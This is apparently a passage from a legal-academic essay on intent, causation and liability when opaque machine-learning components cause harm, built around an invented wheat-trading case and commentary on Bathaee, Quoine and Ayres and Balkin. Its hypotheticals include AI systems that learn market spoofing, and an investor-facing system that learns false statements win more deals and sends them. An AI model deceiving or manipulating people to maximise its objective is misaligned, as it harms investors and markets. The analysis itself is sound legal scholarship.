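# Accountability for harms caused by opaque machine-learning components: intent, causation and controllability

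## Intent, causation and opaque learned components: the basic ideas

In most legal systems, accountability for harm depends on what people intended, what they knew or should have known, and what their conduct caused. Courts developed these tests for people and for organisations made up of people. Lenders, hospitals, carmakers and trading firms now leave many decisions to learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. These components are often opaque, meaning that nobody, including their makers, can say how they reached a particular output. Lawyers disagree about whether the old tests still work for opaque components.

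Take an invented case. A trading firm buys a learned component from a software developer and lets it trade wheat futures with no human approving the orders. One afternoon the component places several thousand large sell orders and cancels nearly all of them within a second. Other traders mistake the orders for real supply, and the price drops. A farmers' cooperative that has to sell that day loses $2 million, while the firm profits from the fall. Neither the firm (the deployer) nor the developer can explain why the component traded as it did. A court hearing the cooperative's claim, or a prosecution of the firm, would have to work through questions like these:

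- Did anyone at either company mean to push the price down, or know that the component would do it?
- If not, did anyone notice the risk and carry on, or miss a risk that a competent firm would have noticed?
- Would the cooperative have kept its money if the firm or the developer had acted differently?
- Was a loss of that kind foreseeable when the firm switched the component on?
- Does the claim depend on anybody's fault in the first place?

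### The culpability ladder

American criminal law has the most orderly vocabulary for states of mind. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures, sets out four grades of culpability. In *Stated Culpability Requirements*, Scott England (2022) counts twenty-five states whose provisions show the Code's influence.

Purpose ranks highest. A person acts purposely towards a result when it is his "conscious object" to cause it, as it would be for a head of trading who bought the component because it could drive prices down. Knowledge ranks second and requires awareness that the result is practically certain to follow, whether or not the person wants it. The head of trading would have this awareness if he cared only about profit but had watched the price fall in every trial run and fully expected it to fall again. A person is reckless when he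 consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as the head of trading would if he read an engineer's report that the component had moved the price in three trials out of fifty and launched it anyway. Negligence ranks lowest and requires no awareness of the risk. An example is a firm where nobody ran a trial, though any careful firm would have run one and seen the danger.

Proof of a higher level of culpability always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a criminal statute does not specify a level, the *Model Penal Code* sets recklessness as the minimum. The Code also uses "intentionally" to mean only "purposely", whereas many other areas of law also treat a person as intending a result if they know it is practically certain.

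For opaque components, the most important distinction is between recklessness and negligence. Purpose, knowledge and recklessness all depend on a person's actual state of mind. Negligence is an objective standard, so the court compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. A firm that had no idea what its component would do has a good defence to a charge that it acted knowingly, but it may have none to a charge of negligence, because its ignorance could itself be the fault.

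### How courts find out what someone intended

Nobody can observe a state of mind directly, so lawyers prove it with indirect evidence. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) lists the usual kinds. Witnesses testify and are cross-examined. E-mails, letters and memos show what someone expected at the time. In one case, the federal appeals court in Washington relied on e-mails and recorded telephone calls as circumstantial evidence of intent. Courts also use rules of thumb about human behaviour. For example, a jury may infer that a defendant who intimidates a witness knew he was guilty.

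Courts normally establish intent by this kind of inference. In *Morissette v. United States*, which Gervais and Nay cite in *The Phantom Agent*, the Supreme Court refused to let the government convict a man of stealing its property without proof of criminal intent, but it assumed that juries would infer that intent from the circumstances. When the defendant is a company, prosecutors in English criminal law generally must also find a human being whose state of mind the court can attribute to the company, unless a statute provides another route.

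In the wheat case, a prosecutor would look for a message in which somebody at the firm hoped for a price fall, or a test report that somebody read. If neither exists, the component itself is a poor substitute because it contains no written record of its reasons.

### Why different wrongs need different states of mind

The mental state required for liability depends on the distinction the law is meant to draw. Criminal punishment carries stigma and prison, and courts reserve the heaviest penalties for people who chose the harm. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that a reckless offence could not count as a "violent felony" and so help trigger a fifteen-year minimum sentence. Justice Elena Kagan's plurality opinion, which The ALI Adviser summarises, contrasted insufficient concern about a risk with "a deliberate choice with full awareness of consequent harm."

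A high requirement also makes liability harder to establish, because purpose is the hardest state of mind to prove. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a 2023 case about threats, the U.S. Supreme Court chose recklessness as the standard. It reasoned that some mental element was necessary to avoid chilling lawful speech, but that requiring purpose or knowledge would make it too hard for states to act against real threats. Some of the "public welfare" or "regulatory" offences described in the Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea* require no guilty state of mind at all.

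Market manipulation requires a high level of intent for a practical reason. Every large order moves the price a little, so the effect on price alone is not enough to distinguish a manipulator from an ordinary seller. A federal court in Illinois, in a decision that Bathaee quotes, therefore required proof that the accused acted with "the purpose or conscious object" of influencing prices. Under that test, the cooperative needs to prove this purpose as well as what happened to the price.

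Fraud rules often cover recklessness as well as knowledge, because indifference to the truth is closer to fraud than to an innocent mistake. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives an example under the Financial Services Act 2012, which makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make false statements to induce investment. A company lets an AI system write to investors. The system learns that false statements bring in more agreements, and it sends them without any employee checking. Knowledge is hard to prove because no one at the company knew of any particular statement. Proving recklessness requires showing that the company was aware of a risk of false statements and took it unreasonably. This may also be hard if the risk looked remote after careful development and testing. If neither knowledge nor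 recklessness can be proved, no one can be convicted of the offence, even though investors were deceived.

Discrimination law uses more than one standard. A person who accuses a US public body of violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection must prove discriminatory intent, and unequal results are not enough. Federal employment law also prohibits a hiring practice that shuts out one group without adequate business justification, even if nobody meant it to. The distinction matters for learned components because they can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. The legal scholar Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, recounts how Amazon trained a résumé-screening tool on ten years of data and shut it down after programmers discovered that it had learned to mark down women's applications. On his account, the disadvantage came from patterns in the data.

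Civil negligence, by contrast, exists mainly to compensate people harmed by carelessness, so the claimant need not show what the defendant had in mind. The threshold is also lower than for criminal negligence, which under the *Model Penal Code* requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. A civil claimant need only show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care.

### Causation and foreseeability

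Even a malicious state of mind does not make a person liable for a harm that something else caused. Lawyers divide causation into a factual question and a legal one. In factual causation, a but-for cause is a condition without which the harm would not have happened. Civil claimants usually have to prove such a cause on the balance of probabilities, and criminal prosecutors beyond reasonable doubt.

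The answer depends heavily on which conduct the claimant complains about. If the firm had never switched the component on, the cooperative would have sold at the normal price, and no one needs to understand the component to see that. But switching on a trading program is not in itself a breach of duty. If the complaint is that the firm skipped a test, the cooperative has to show that the test would have revealed the behaviour and that the firm would then have stopped or changed the component. If the complaint is that the developer trained the component on bad data, somebody has to work out what it would have done after training on better data, and its opacity makes that harder.

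But-for causes extend back indefinitely (the cooperative's loss also depended on the domestication of wheat), so courts need a limit. In American law the limit is proximate cause, which a federal appeals court, in another decision that Bathaee cites, described as requiring an injury "reasonably foreseeable or anticipated as a natural consequence" of the defendant's conduct. English lawyers call the limit legal causation and also rely on reasonable foreseeability. Both systems recognise intervening causes, which are later events so unconnected with the original conduct that it would be unjust to attribute the harm to that conduct. The Law Commission notes that a defendant might try to argue that an AI system's unpredicted output is an intervening cause.

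A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated that kind of harm. The Law Commission explains that under English negligence law, even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the exact mechanism need not be. The firm may never have imagined thousands of one-second orders, but it could still have anticipated that an unsupervised trading program might distort a price and cost other traders money. A foreseeable harm does not by itself make the firm liable, because a defendant who took all reasonable precautions has breached no duty.

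The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that writes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, considered these rules in July 2026. According to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce kept the but-for test but accepted that opacity makes it harder to satisfy. The Law Gazette reported the Taskforce's warning that "liability gaps" may emerge in proving causation when autonomous systems make decisions.

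### Fault liability and strict liability

The discussion so far has assumed that the claimant must prove fault. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes fault liability from two other routes to compensation. Under fault liability, the injured person must show that the defendant caused the damage intentionally or negligently. Under strict liability, someone who runs a dangerous activity for their own ends bears the loss when that danger causes harm, however careful they were, and the victim must prove only that the harm came from that risk. Product liability is a special regime in which the victim doesn't have to prove anything about the producer's conduct, but must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage.

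Removing the fault requirement therefore ends the inquiry into minds, but the claimant must still prove causation. With an opaque component, the change may help the claimant less than one would hope, because identifying a defect is much the same technical problem as identifying a careless design choice. Strict liability is also narrow in scope. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that, outside product liability, English law generally imposes no liability without fault, and Stevens & Bolton add that the product rules cover AI only when it is part of a physical product. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), if no one is at fault, whoever suffers the loss generally bears it. The cooperative's loss came from a piece of software, so it would most likely have to prove fault to recover compensation.

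### How training makes a component, and why nobody can read it

A learned component is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To make one that trades wheat, the developer first picks an objective, the score that training is meant to raise, such as average profit in a simulated market. The developer then collects data, perhaps five years of order records, to build the simulation. The weights start out roughly random. The training program runs the component on some of the data, computes the score, and works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the score. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that raises the score. In symbols, each step replaces a weight *w* with *w* + η × ∂*J*/∂*w*, where *J* is the score, ∂*J*/∂*w* is the rate at which the score changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. After millions of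 these steps, the component trades well, at least in the simulation.

If placing and cancelling sell orders happened to precede profitable price falls in the simulation, the training adjustments would strengthen whatever combination of weights produces that pattern of orders. No programmer has to think of the tactic, and the training program cannot mark it as improper unless the objective penalises it.

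A conventional trading program might contain the line "if a sell order is about to be filled, cancel it". A prosecutor could show that line to a jury, much like a memo, because someone typed it, its function is obvious, and its author can explain under oath what it was for. A learned weight of 0.0173 has no author in that sense. It also has no meaning alone, since it contributes to many different outputs and each output depends on a vast number of weights. Bathaee describes deep neural networks, the most common kind of large learned component, as spreading both information and decision-making across thousands of artificial neurons.

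A learned component is not always harder to read than a hand-written program. A model with five weights is easy to read, while a large program that dozens of people have patched over twenty years may be hard to read. Even with the largest learned component, it is still clear that a person chose the objective, selected the data, and decided what the component could do without human approval.

Opacity has several sources, which call for different remedies. One is secrecy. In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin man challenged a sentence that rested partly on COMPAS, a commercial program for estimating the risk of reoffending, whose method was a trade secret. He lost, partly because the score was not the only basis for the sentence, although one judge remarked that the developers had given few answers to questions about how the program worked. Another source is lack of expertise, as when a specialist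 can follow code that a judge cannot. Chesterman argues that neither poses a new problem for law, because a court can order disclosure of the secret and call experts to explain the rest. That is right in principle, but the Law Commission points out that expert evidence is expensive and that an injured person may struggle to obtain the data an expert would need.

Some components are too complex for even experts to explain. Chesterman gives the example of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. Its programmers could not explain how it arrived at the strategies that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In discussing evidence, Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that an expert with the source code, the trained weights and all the data may still find it difficult or impossible to say how they combined to form one decision. Bathaee classifies such components as weak or strong black boxes,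 depending on how much analysis can reveal about them. In the wheat case, a court order would give the cooperative the weights, but its expert could then truthfully report that they do not show why the component sold.

### Four views and four disputed points

Engineers, by contrast, tend to start by asking whether they can steer a system, keep it within bounds and test that it stays there. A component might meet these requirements even if no one can explain its individual outputs.

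Writers take four views on how the legal and engineering questions are related. Bathaee argues that the existing legal tests of intent and causation fail when a component is opaque, so the tests have to change. Others locate responsibility in human choices about design and deployment, which a court can examine even if the component is opaque. Gervais and Nay argue that the law can treat a system's own conduct as intentional for particular purposes while people and companies remain liable. The fourth view, from engineering, is that controlling a component's behaviour takes priority over explaining it. These views differ on whether unpredictable output makes a harm unforeseeable, what an investigator can prove by running a component on changed inputs, how to trace a harm to a human decision and who must prove the link, and whether control over a system determines who is responsible for it.

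## The view that opacity defeats the legal tests

Bathaee, a practising lawyer with a degree in computer science, argued fully for this view in 2018. His argument is mostly about proof. When a learned component makes the decision, he argues, the usual evidence of what people wrote, said and did either does not exist or reveals nothing about the harm, so the claimant loses however bad the conduct was. The heaviest penalties also tend to require proof of intent, so the most serious wrongs would go unpunished.

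### Strong and weak black boxes

Bathaee uses "black box" to mean a component whose decisions people can neither fully understand nor predict. He distinguishes strong black boxes from weak ones by how much an analyst can recover afterwards. With a strong black box, the analyst cannot find out how the component reached a decision, which information determined it, or how the variables rank in importance, even by experimenting on the component after the event. An analyst who probes a weak black box can obtain a loose ranking of the variables, which allows some rough prediction. If a weak black box estimates house prices, for example, an expert might learn that bathrooms generally count for more than floor area.

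He traces opacity to two technical causes, the complexity of deep neural networks and what he calls dimensionality. He illustrates dimensionality with the support vector machine, an older method that sorts cases by drawing a boundary between them. With two variables, such as height and weight, the boundary is a line on a graph, and the method picks the line that leaves the widest gap on either side. With three variables the boundary is a plane, and with a thousand nobody can picture it. So even a comparatively simple model can be a black box. This argument is stronger for the curved boundaries he also describes than for flat ones, where each variable has a single coefficient that an expert can read.

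In a footnote, Bathaee concedes that the strong and weak boxes are idealisations and that real systems may show only some of these limits. The article's most sweeping conclusions depend on the strong box, but few real systems can fit that description exactly, because anyone who holds a working copy of a component can at least run it again on altered inputs. The technical claims also date from 2018, when Bathaee put the largest networks at hundreds of thousands of neurons and expected them to become more opaque as they grew. Networks have since become far larger, but researchers have also built better tools for probing them.

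### What written rules can prove

Opaque models could deprive courts of evidence that older trading programs provided, because programmers wrote the older programs' rules by hand and could testify about them. In *United States v. Coscia*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2017, the trader Coscia was accused of spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel so that other traders react to them. Bathaee recounts that Jeremiah Park, who designed the software, told the court that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market. Park's rules did this by cancelling the large orders after a short time, usually measured in milliseconds, or when another trader filled part of them, or once Coscia's small orders had gone through. The trading records also supported the accusation, with an order-to-fill ratio of 1,600 percent for Coscia against 91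 percent for other participants.

This was the only criminal conviction for spoofing when Bathaee wrote, but there have been others since. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* reports that in August 2025 the same court rejected the arguments of three former JPMorgan commodities traders in *United States v. Smith*.

Part of the evidence against Coscia was his conversation with Park. If he had asked Park for a learned component that would pump the market, Park could have testified to that too. But if the tactic had emerged from training without anyone asking for it, there would have been no such conversation to testify about.

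Written rules can also clear a programmer of sharp practice, as they did in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that posted most of the exchange's own quotes, so that program lost access to outside prices. Buy and sell offers on the exchange dwindled. The exchange's software then classed two customers as unable to cover their loans and bought ether on their behalf at the best available price. That price came from a trading firm, B2C2, whose program had fallen back on a preset figure of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin from thirteen trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

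Quoine's main defence was that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 knew, or should have known, about the mistake. But no human at B2C2 had known that the trades were taking place. The Singapore Court of Appeal therefore examined the mind of Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed almost all of B2C2's program. It asked whether he had set the fallback price with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit that. The majority found that he had not. He wanted to keep the program running when the exchange had few or no offers, and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. To know of the customers' mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm" that began with Quoine's own software failure. Jonathan Mance dissented because he thought it enough that B2C2's people recognised a fundamental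 error as soon as they saw the trades the next morning, when Boonen sent an e-mail headed "Major Quoine database breakdown".

The majority limited its approach to deterministic programs, which it defined as those that always produce the same output from the same input and do just what someone programmed them to do. The trial judge had set the same limit. He said the two firms' programs "have no mind of their own" (quoted in Daley, 2019), and he expected the law to develop for systems that arguably do. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* also doubts that a programmer's knowledge is the right thing to examine when a learned component made the decision.

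Writers often mark this limit in the wrong place by calling learned components non-deterministic. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the Singapore case, describes them as systems whose output may vary even when the input does not. But once training stops, a neural network will in principle always give the same output for the same input, unless its designers add randomness. Many learned components therefore satisfy the half of the court's definition that concerns repeatability, but not the other half, because nobody programmed the particular response. Boonen could explain the figure of 10 because he had picked it, and the same article notes that each step in a system of written rules can likewise be traced to a programmer's decision.

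Suppose a court put the *Quoine* question to the developer of the wheat-trading component. If asked why the component places thousands of sell orders and cancels them, the developer could truthfully answer that no one told it to. The developer could still explain why profit was the objective, where the training data came from, and why the component could trade without approval. Those answers are evidence, but they concern a much more general decision than the one that hurt the cooperative. In Bathaee's view, a developer who could have prohibited the tactic but did not was probably negligent, and negligence does not prove fraud or manipulation.

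Albert and Brown (2024), in *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, draw the same contrast six years later. With a learning system that assesses credit applications, they write, the programmer sets the task but cannot anticipate which factors the system will come to use or how it will weigh them. (*Iudex* is Latin for a judge, and their threshold is the point at which a machine's decisions go beyond its initial programming.)

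### Three kinds of intent test

Bathaee divides intent tests by what the claimant must prove, and he argues that opacity undermines each kind in its own way.

An effect intent test requires proof that someone meant to bring about a forbidden result. His example is a system of neural networks that trades shares. Its designer gives it price data, business news and a Twitter account, and tells it to maximise profit. Within months it makes money consistently. It places orders and withdraws many of them. It has also learned to retweet news articles before and after it trades, and the designer cannot work out why. One day a share it often trades crashes within seconds, and the system profits. Investors sue, alleging phantom orders and false statements.

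The designer replies that he gave the system a lawful goal and that the retweeting surprised him too. Bathaee thinks this defence would nearly always succeed. The system has no intent of its own, so the court can only examine the designer's, and nothing shows that he wanted prices distorted. If the system is a weak black box, an expert may find out what sort of tweet influenced it, but will not be able to reconstruct its strategy. The same problem could arise even with programs that follow written rules. Bathaee imagines one that trades honestly 90 percent of the time and spoofs the other 10 percent, so its designer could show the judge hundreds of thousands of legitimate trades.

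This example focuses on what the designer knew in advance, but a firm that runs a component for months keeps learning about it. In *Quoine*, the Singapore Court of Appeal was willing to count knowledge that the programmer, or whoever ran the program, gained at any time before the contract was formed, if that person then let the program keep running to take advantage. Bathaee himself suggests that a trader whose system keeps placing and cancelling orders may be wilfully blind if he neither monitors nor limits it. For wilful blindness, American courts require that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. So the difficulty is greatest on a component's first day. After a month of reports full of cancelled orders, the head of trading at the wheat firm would find it much harder to claim ignorance. A prosecutor who has to prove purpose, as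 in a manipulation case, would still need more evidence.

A basis intent test concerns the reasons behind a decision or opinion. Bathaee's example is a bank that uses a learned component to value houses, lends against them, and sells investors securities backed by the loans. The valuations turn out to be wrong. American courts treat valuations as opinions, and under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it is wrong. The bank can say that it built a sophisticated system, checked it against past sales and believed the results.

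Under *Omnicare*, investors can also claim that an opinion misled them by omission because it implied something untrue about how the speaker reached it. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has not consulted a lawyer. An investor might similarly allege that the bank's component ignored floor area. The bank would answer that the component received the floor area of every house. If the component is a weak black box, the bank might add that floor area ranked below bathrooms in importance. The investor could not show that this weighting was improper or that a different one would have produced better valuations. Bathaee concludes that users of such components would be functionally immune from such claims.

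The immunity is narrower than it sounds because he assumes, in another footnote, that the bank designed and tested the component properly. A bank that did no testing would be in much the same position as the company that never asked a lawyer, and an investor could prove the omission from the bank's own records without understanding the component. If the bank did test it thoroughly and said so honestly, it is less obvious that the investor has been wronged. It is still troubling that an investor usually has to make specific allegations before seeing any of the bank's records.

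Opacity causes more trouble where the actual reason for a decision determines whether it was lawful. A dominant company may usually refuse to deal with a rival, but it risks liability under US antitrust law if its only reason is to exclude that rival. Bathaee imagines a software company that uses a learned component to prune features from its product, and the component removes one on which a competitor depends. The component may have removed the feature because it was slow, or because it had data on profits and removing features that rivals needed increased them. Examining the component would not show which explanation was correct, and the company could say that it did not know which features would be removed.

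A gatekeeping intent test bars some claims unless the claimant shows intent at the start. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), for example, the Supreme Court held that unequal results do not violate equal protection without discriminatory intent. Bathaee applies this rule to a judge who takes sentencing recommendations from a component trained on years of past sentences. If those sentences were biased and postcodes in the data correlate with race, the component may reproduce the bias through the postcode. A defendant could show unequal results, but the judge did not intend them and the component has no intent.

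A ranking of variables would not help much either, because it describes the component's behaviour across many cases and the defendant's complaint is about one. Postcode might rank third or fourth overall and still decide a particular case, since its influence depends on everything else in the file. Many such claims would also fail before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, so no expert would examine the component.

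Most of the obstacle here comes from *Davis* rather than from opacity. Suppose a legislature published a simple points table for predicting reoffending that added two points for certain postcodes. A defendant would still have to show that somebody chose those postcodes because of race, and courts already dismiss many claims against human officials for lack of such proof, as Bathaee acknowledges. The defendant could at least see the postcodes in the table before the lawsuit began, and so would have something specific to allege.

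### Foreseeable results and traceable harm

The article divides causation tests into two groups. One group, chiefly proximate cause, limits liability to foreseeable results, which rewards precautions by holding people to the consequences they could have guarded against. Bathaee argues that this cannot work when a component finds a counter-intuitive solution or a pattern that no human can perceive. If the component's own creator could not foresee the effects, he reasons, a reasonable person could not have either, and the limit on liability becomes arbitrary. This is probably the most contested step in the article, because Bathaee infers from the unpredictability of an output that the harm was unforeseeable.

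Other tests require a link between the wrongful conduct and the injury. One is reliance, which a victim of fraud usually has to prove. Suppose that an investment fund lets a learned component choose which private companies to buy into, and that one of those companies has lied about a research project that barely exists. The fund can show that the component received figures that depended on the project, such as research spending. But supplying a figure to a component does not prove that the figure affected the result. In a very simple model, the component might calculate

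score = *a* × research spending + *b* × sales + *c* × debt

and buy when the score is high enough. If training had set *a* to zero, the lie made no difference. In a neural network there is no single *a* to look up, because the influence of one figure depends on the values of the others. A human fund manager could simply testify about what persuaded her.

For this reason, Bathaee thinks the fund needs a snapshot, a copy of the component as it stood when it made the decision. An expert can run the copy with the research figures changed and see whether it still recommends the purchase. A later version may not work, because further training changes the weights. He believes a snapshot would be useless for a strong black box, but for a weak one it may be the only way to answer a defendant who says the research figures rarely determined the component's recommendations. In his view, reversing the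 burden of proof would not solve the problem, because the defendant would then have to answer the same unanswerable question.

This failure is partly due to poor record-keeping, and the fund can avoid it by saving a file. The example also depends on the shares being privately traded. On public markets, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) allows courts to presume that investors relied on a price that reflected the lie, unless the defendant proves otherwise.

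Before hearing a case, federal courts apply another such test, the doctrine of standing, which requires a claimant's injury to be "fairly traceable" to the challenged conduct. In a 1976 case, people too poor to pay for hospital care sued the tax authorities over a ruling that let hospitals keep their tax exemption while offering such patients only emergency treatment. The Supreme Court refused to hear them because it was not clear that the ruling had caused the hospitals to turn them away. Bathaee imagines a federal agency that uses a strong black box to allocate oil-drilling rights, and a neighbour whose land is damaged. Judges consider standing at the outset, before any expert has had access to the component, so he expects even a weak black box to defeat many claims.

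His example supports a narrower claim than the one he makes. If the neighbour objects to the drilling licence itself, the licence led to the drilling and the drilling caused the damage, so nobody needs to know why the component selected that plot. Opacity becomes an obstacle only if the neighbour alleges that the component weighed a factor wrongly and that a correct weighing would have sent the drillers elsewhere.

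### Why not require transparency or strict liability?

Bathaee gives three reasons why legislators should not respond to opacity by requiring transparent components. Transparency may be technically impossible, in which case the rule would ban whole classes of system, perhaps including the most capable ones. Regulators would also be choosing designs, for instance by forcing a company to use a smaller and less accurate network because it is easier to interpret. Finally, start-ups could not afford to comply, unlike large firms. He accepts that agencies might still need to set standards for careful design or limit what a component may do.

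The claim of technical impossibility has held up least well, since it rested on a guess about where research would go. Albert and Brown make an objection that does not depend on that guess, which is that knowing how a system works does not oblige the system or its owner to respect any law. They still call transparency an excellent idea and note that the European Union's AI Act provides for it.

Under strict liability, claimants would not have to prove fault, but Bathaee argues that it makes sense only when a maker can anticipate harm and then prevent it or insure against it. Manufacturers of ordinary products have data on how often and how badly their products injure people, while the developer of an opaque component may have none. The threat of unlimited liability would also deter small companies more than rich ones. Albert and Brown also worry about innovation, but they accept that society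 might want that level of caution in the short term. The argument about insurance is weaker, because an insurer needs to know the rate of losses but doesn't need to predict each one.

### The sliding scale

Bathaee would keep the existing tests but relax them depending on how closely humans supervise a component and how transparent it is. He borrows from the law of agency, which governs when one person answers for the acts of another. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone gave the example of a tavern servant who sells bad wine. The master never ordered that sale, but he had given an implied general command to sell wine. Employers can also be liable for their own carelessness in hiring, training or supervising employees.

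| | Transparent component | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | Courts apply the usual tests of intent and causation to the people involved. | The court asks whether the person was justified in relying on something that he could not understand. Blind reliance can itself be evidence of a guilty state of mind. |
| **Less supervision** | Courts relax the tests and ask whether the creator or user took reasonable care in designing, testing, constraining and monitoring the component. | The court asks whether it was reasonable to deploy the component at all. If not, the creator or user is liable even for effects that nobody intended or foresaw. |

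(His prose and his own table do not quite match. In the prose, the third category is a component that is "autonomous but supervised", with no mention of transparency.)

The wheat-trading component belongs in the bottom right-hand corner because nobody approved its orders or can explain them. The cooperative would therefore no longer have to find a person who wanted the price to fall. Bathaee goes further in very dangerous settings. If a component performs medical procedures or trades in a highly interconnected market, he would hold its creator or user liable for it as an employer is liable for an employee, and he admits that this amounts to strict liability. He therefore objects to strict liability only as a general rule. But he argued that strict liability makes sense only when the maker can predict a component's effects, so it is awkward that he imposes it on the components whose effects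 are hardest to predict.

He also adjusts the individual tests. For effect intent and gatekeeping intent, evidence of negligence would be enough when a component acts autonomously. A challenger under *Washington v. Davis* could obtain discovery by showing that the government had been sufficiently careless in training, testing or deploying its component. For basis intent, the use of an autonomous black box would count as initial evidence that the user had no sufficient justification other than the component's record of accuracy, and the user would have to prove otherwise.

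For proximate cause, he moves the question back to the moment of deployment. The court would ask whether harm of that sort was a foreseeable consequence of letting a black box act alone, not whether anyone could have foreseen the particular harm. He calls this a question of "conceivability, not foreseeability", but conceivability is a much looser standard. Almost anyone can conceive of a harm once it has happened, so that test would hardly limit liability. Asking whether the kind of harm was foreseeable would limit it, but this closely resembles existing negligence law, which already asks only about the kind of harm. If that version is right, proximate cause needed less change than he claims.

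The larger drawback of the scheme is that it turns most questions about intent into questions about care. That suits compensation claims, and would leave the cooperative much better off, but it suits manipulation and fraud less well. Under the relaxed test, a court could hold a firm liable for manipulation because it had tested its software badly, even though manipulators differ from ordinary sellers in their purpose. Bathaee does not say whether the relaxed test should also apply in criminal cases. If it does, people could go to prison for carelessness under statutes meant for deliberate wrongdoers. Otherwise, the gap he set out to close remains in criminal law.

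Albert and Brown accept his diagnosis but have less confidence in lawsuits, which come after the harm. They would prohibit certain high-risk machine decisions outright, regulate the rest according to risk, and require human oversight. This would avoid stretching the meaning of intent, but courts would still have to apply the old tests whenever a permitted component injured someone.

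## The view that responsibility lies in human choices

The problem Bathaee describes arises when a court looks for the reasons behind a single output. Other writers would have the court look instead at the people who chose the component's objective, its training data and its freedom to act. They differ on how to judge those people. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the premise that AI programs have no intentions and would judge the people behind a program by what a reasonable person would have done. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, finds human intentions at every stage of a system's life and would hold each person responsible for their own. In the wheat case, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the trading firm and the developer were careful enough, while Hilbert would ask what each of them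 intended and how close that came to what happened.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin, who teach law at Yale, compare an AI program to an agent in the legal sense, someone who acts on another person's behalf. A court can examine a human agent's state of mind, but in their view a program has none. If liability depended on the agent's intent, a firm could avoid liability by replacing its traders with software. They therefore propose that nobody should owe less care because a program did the work.

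Ayres and Balkin's remedy combines two methods that courts already use for companies and other bodies without a single mind. The first is ascribed intention, where a court treats an actor as having intended a result, whatever the actor had in mind. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is the objective standard used in negligence law. Ayres and Balkin would apply it to the people who design, maintain and use a program, wherever a human wrongdoer's liability would depend on purpose, knowledge or recklessness. Duties that are already objective would stay as they are. For example, a company that uses a program to manage clients' savings as a fiduciary would owe those clients the same very high standard of care as a human adviser.

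Existing law supports ascribed intention less than they suggest. They write that the law of intentional torts (civil wrongs such as assault and deceit) presumes that people who injure others intended the consequences. But the passage they cite from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, covers only an actor who knows that the consequences are certain or substantially certain, and a foreseeable consequence may be quite unlikely. The presumption would also cover honest trades in the wheat case. Any large sale foreseeably lowers the price, so a court would have to presume that every program making one intends to lower it, although a human who placed the same orders honestly would have committed no offence. The objective standard avoids this problem because the court would ask whether a careful firm would have tested for fake orders and blocked them.

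Ayres and Balkin argue that the law sometimes requires more than carelessness because subjective tests, which depend on what the defendant actually thought, protect human liberty. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Under a weaker test, people might keep quiet about public figures for fear of making an honest mistake. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about threats in *Counterman*. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reasoning does not extend to programs, which have no political liberty and cannot be frightened into silence. They consider the objection that readers have a right to receive what a program writes. They reply that courts do not excuse a human who defames someone with actual malice merely because other people wanted to listen.

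The people who pay the damages can still become too cautious, though. A developer that loses a few defamation cases might train its chatbot to refuse all questions about named people, and users would lose true answers along with false ones. So the argument shows that a program needs no protection for its own sake, but its makers and readers may need some. The argument is even weaker in a criminal case, because the defendant who risks prison is human.

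### Defamation and copyright

If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, Ayres and Balkin think a court should treat the chatbot as a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it does not investigate its sources before it writes. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter harmful output and deal with new problems as they appeared. They would also have to warn users, but a warning would not excuse a careless design. Ordinary law would still apply to users, with some additions. Someone who prompts a chatbot for damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, would be acting with actual malice. Someone who publishes a chatbot's claims without checking them could be negligent.

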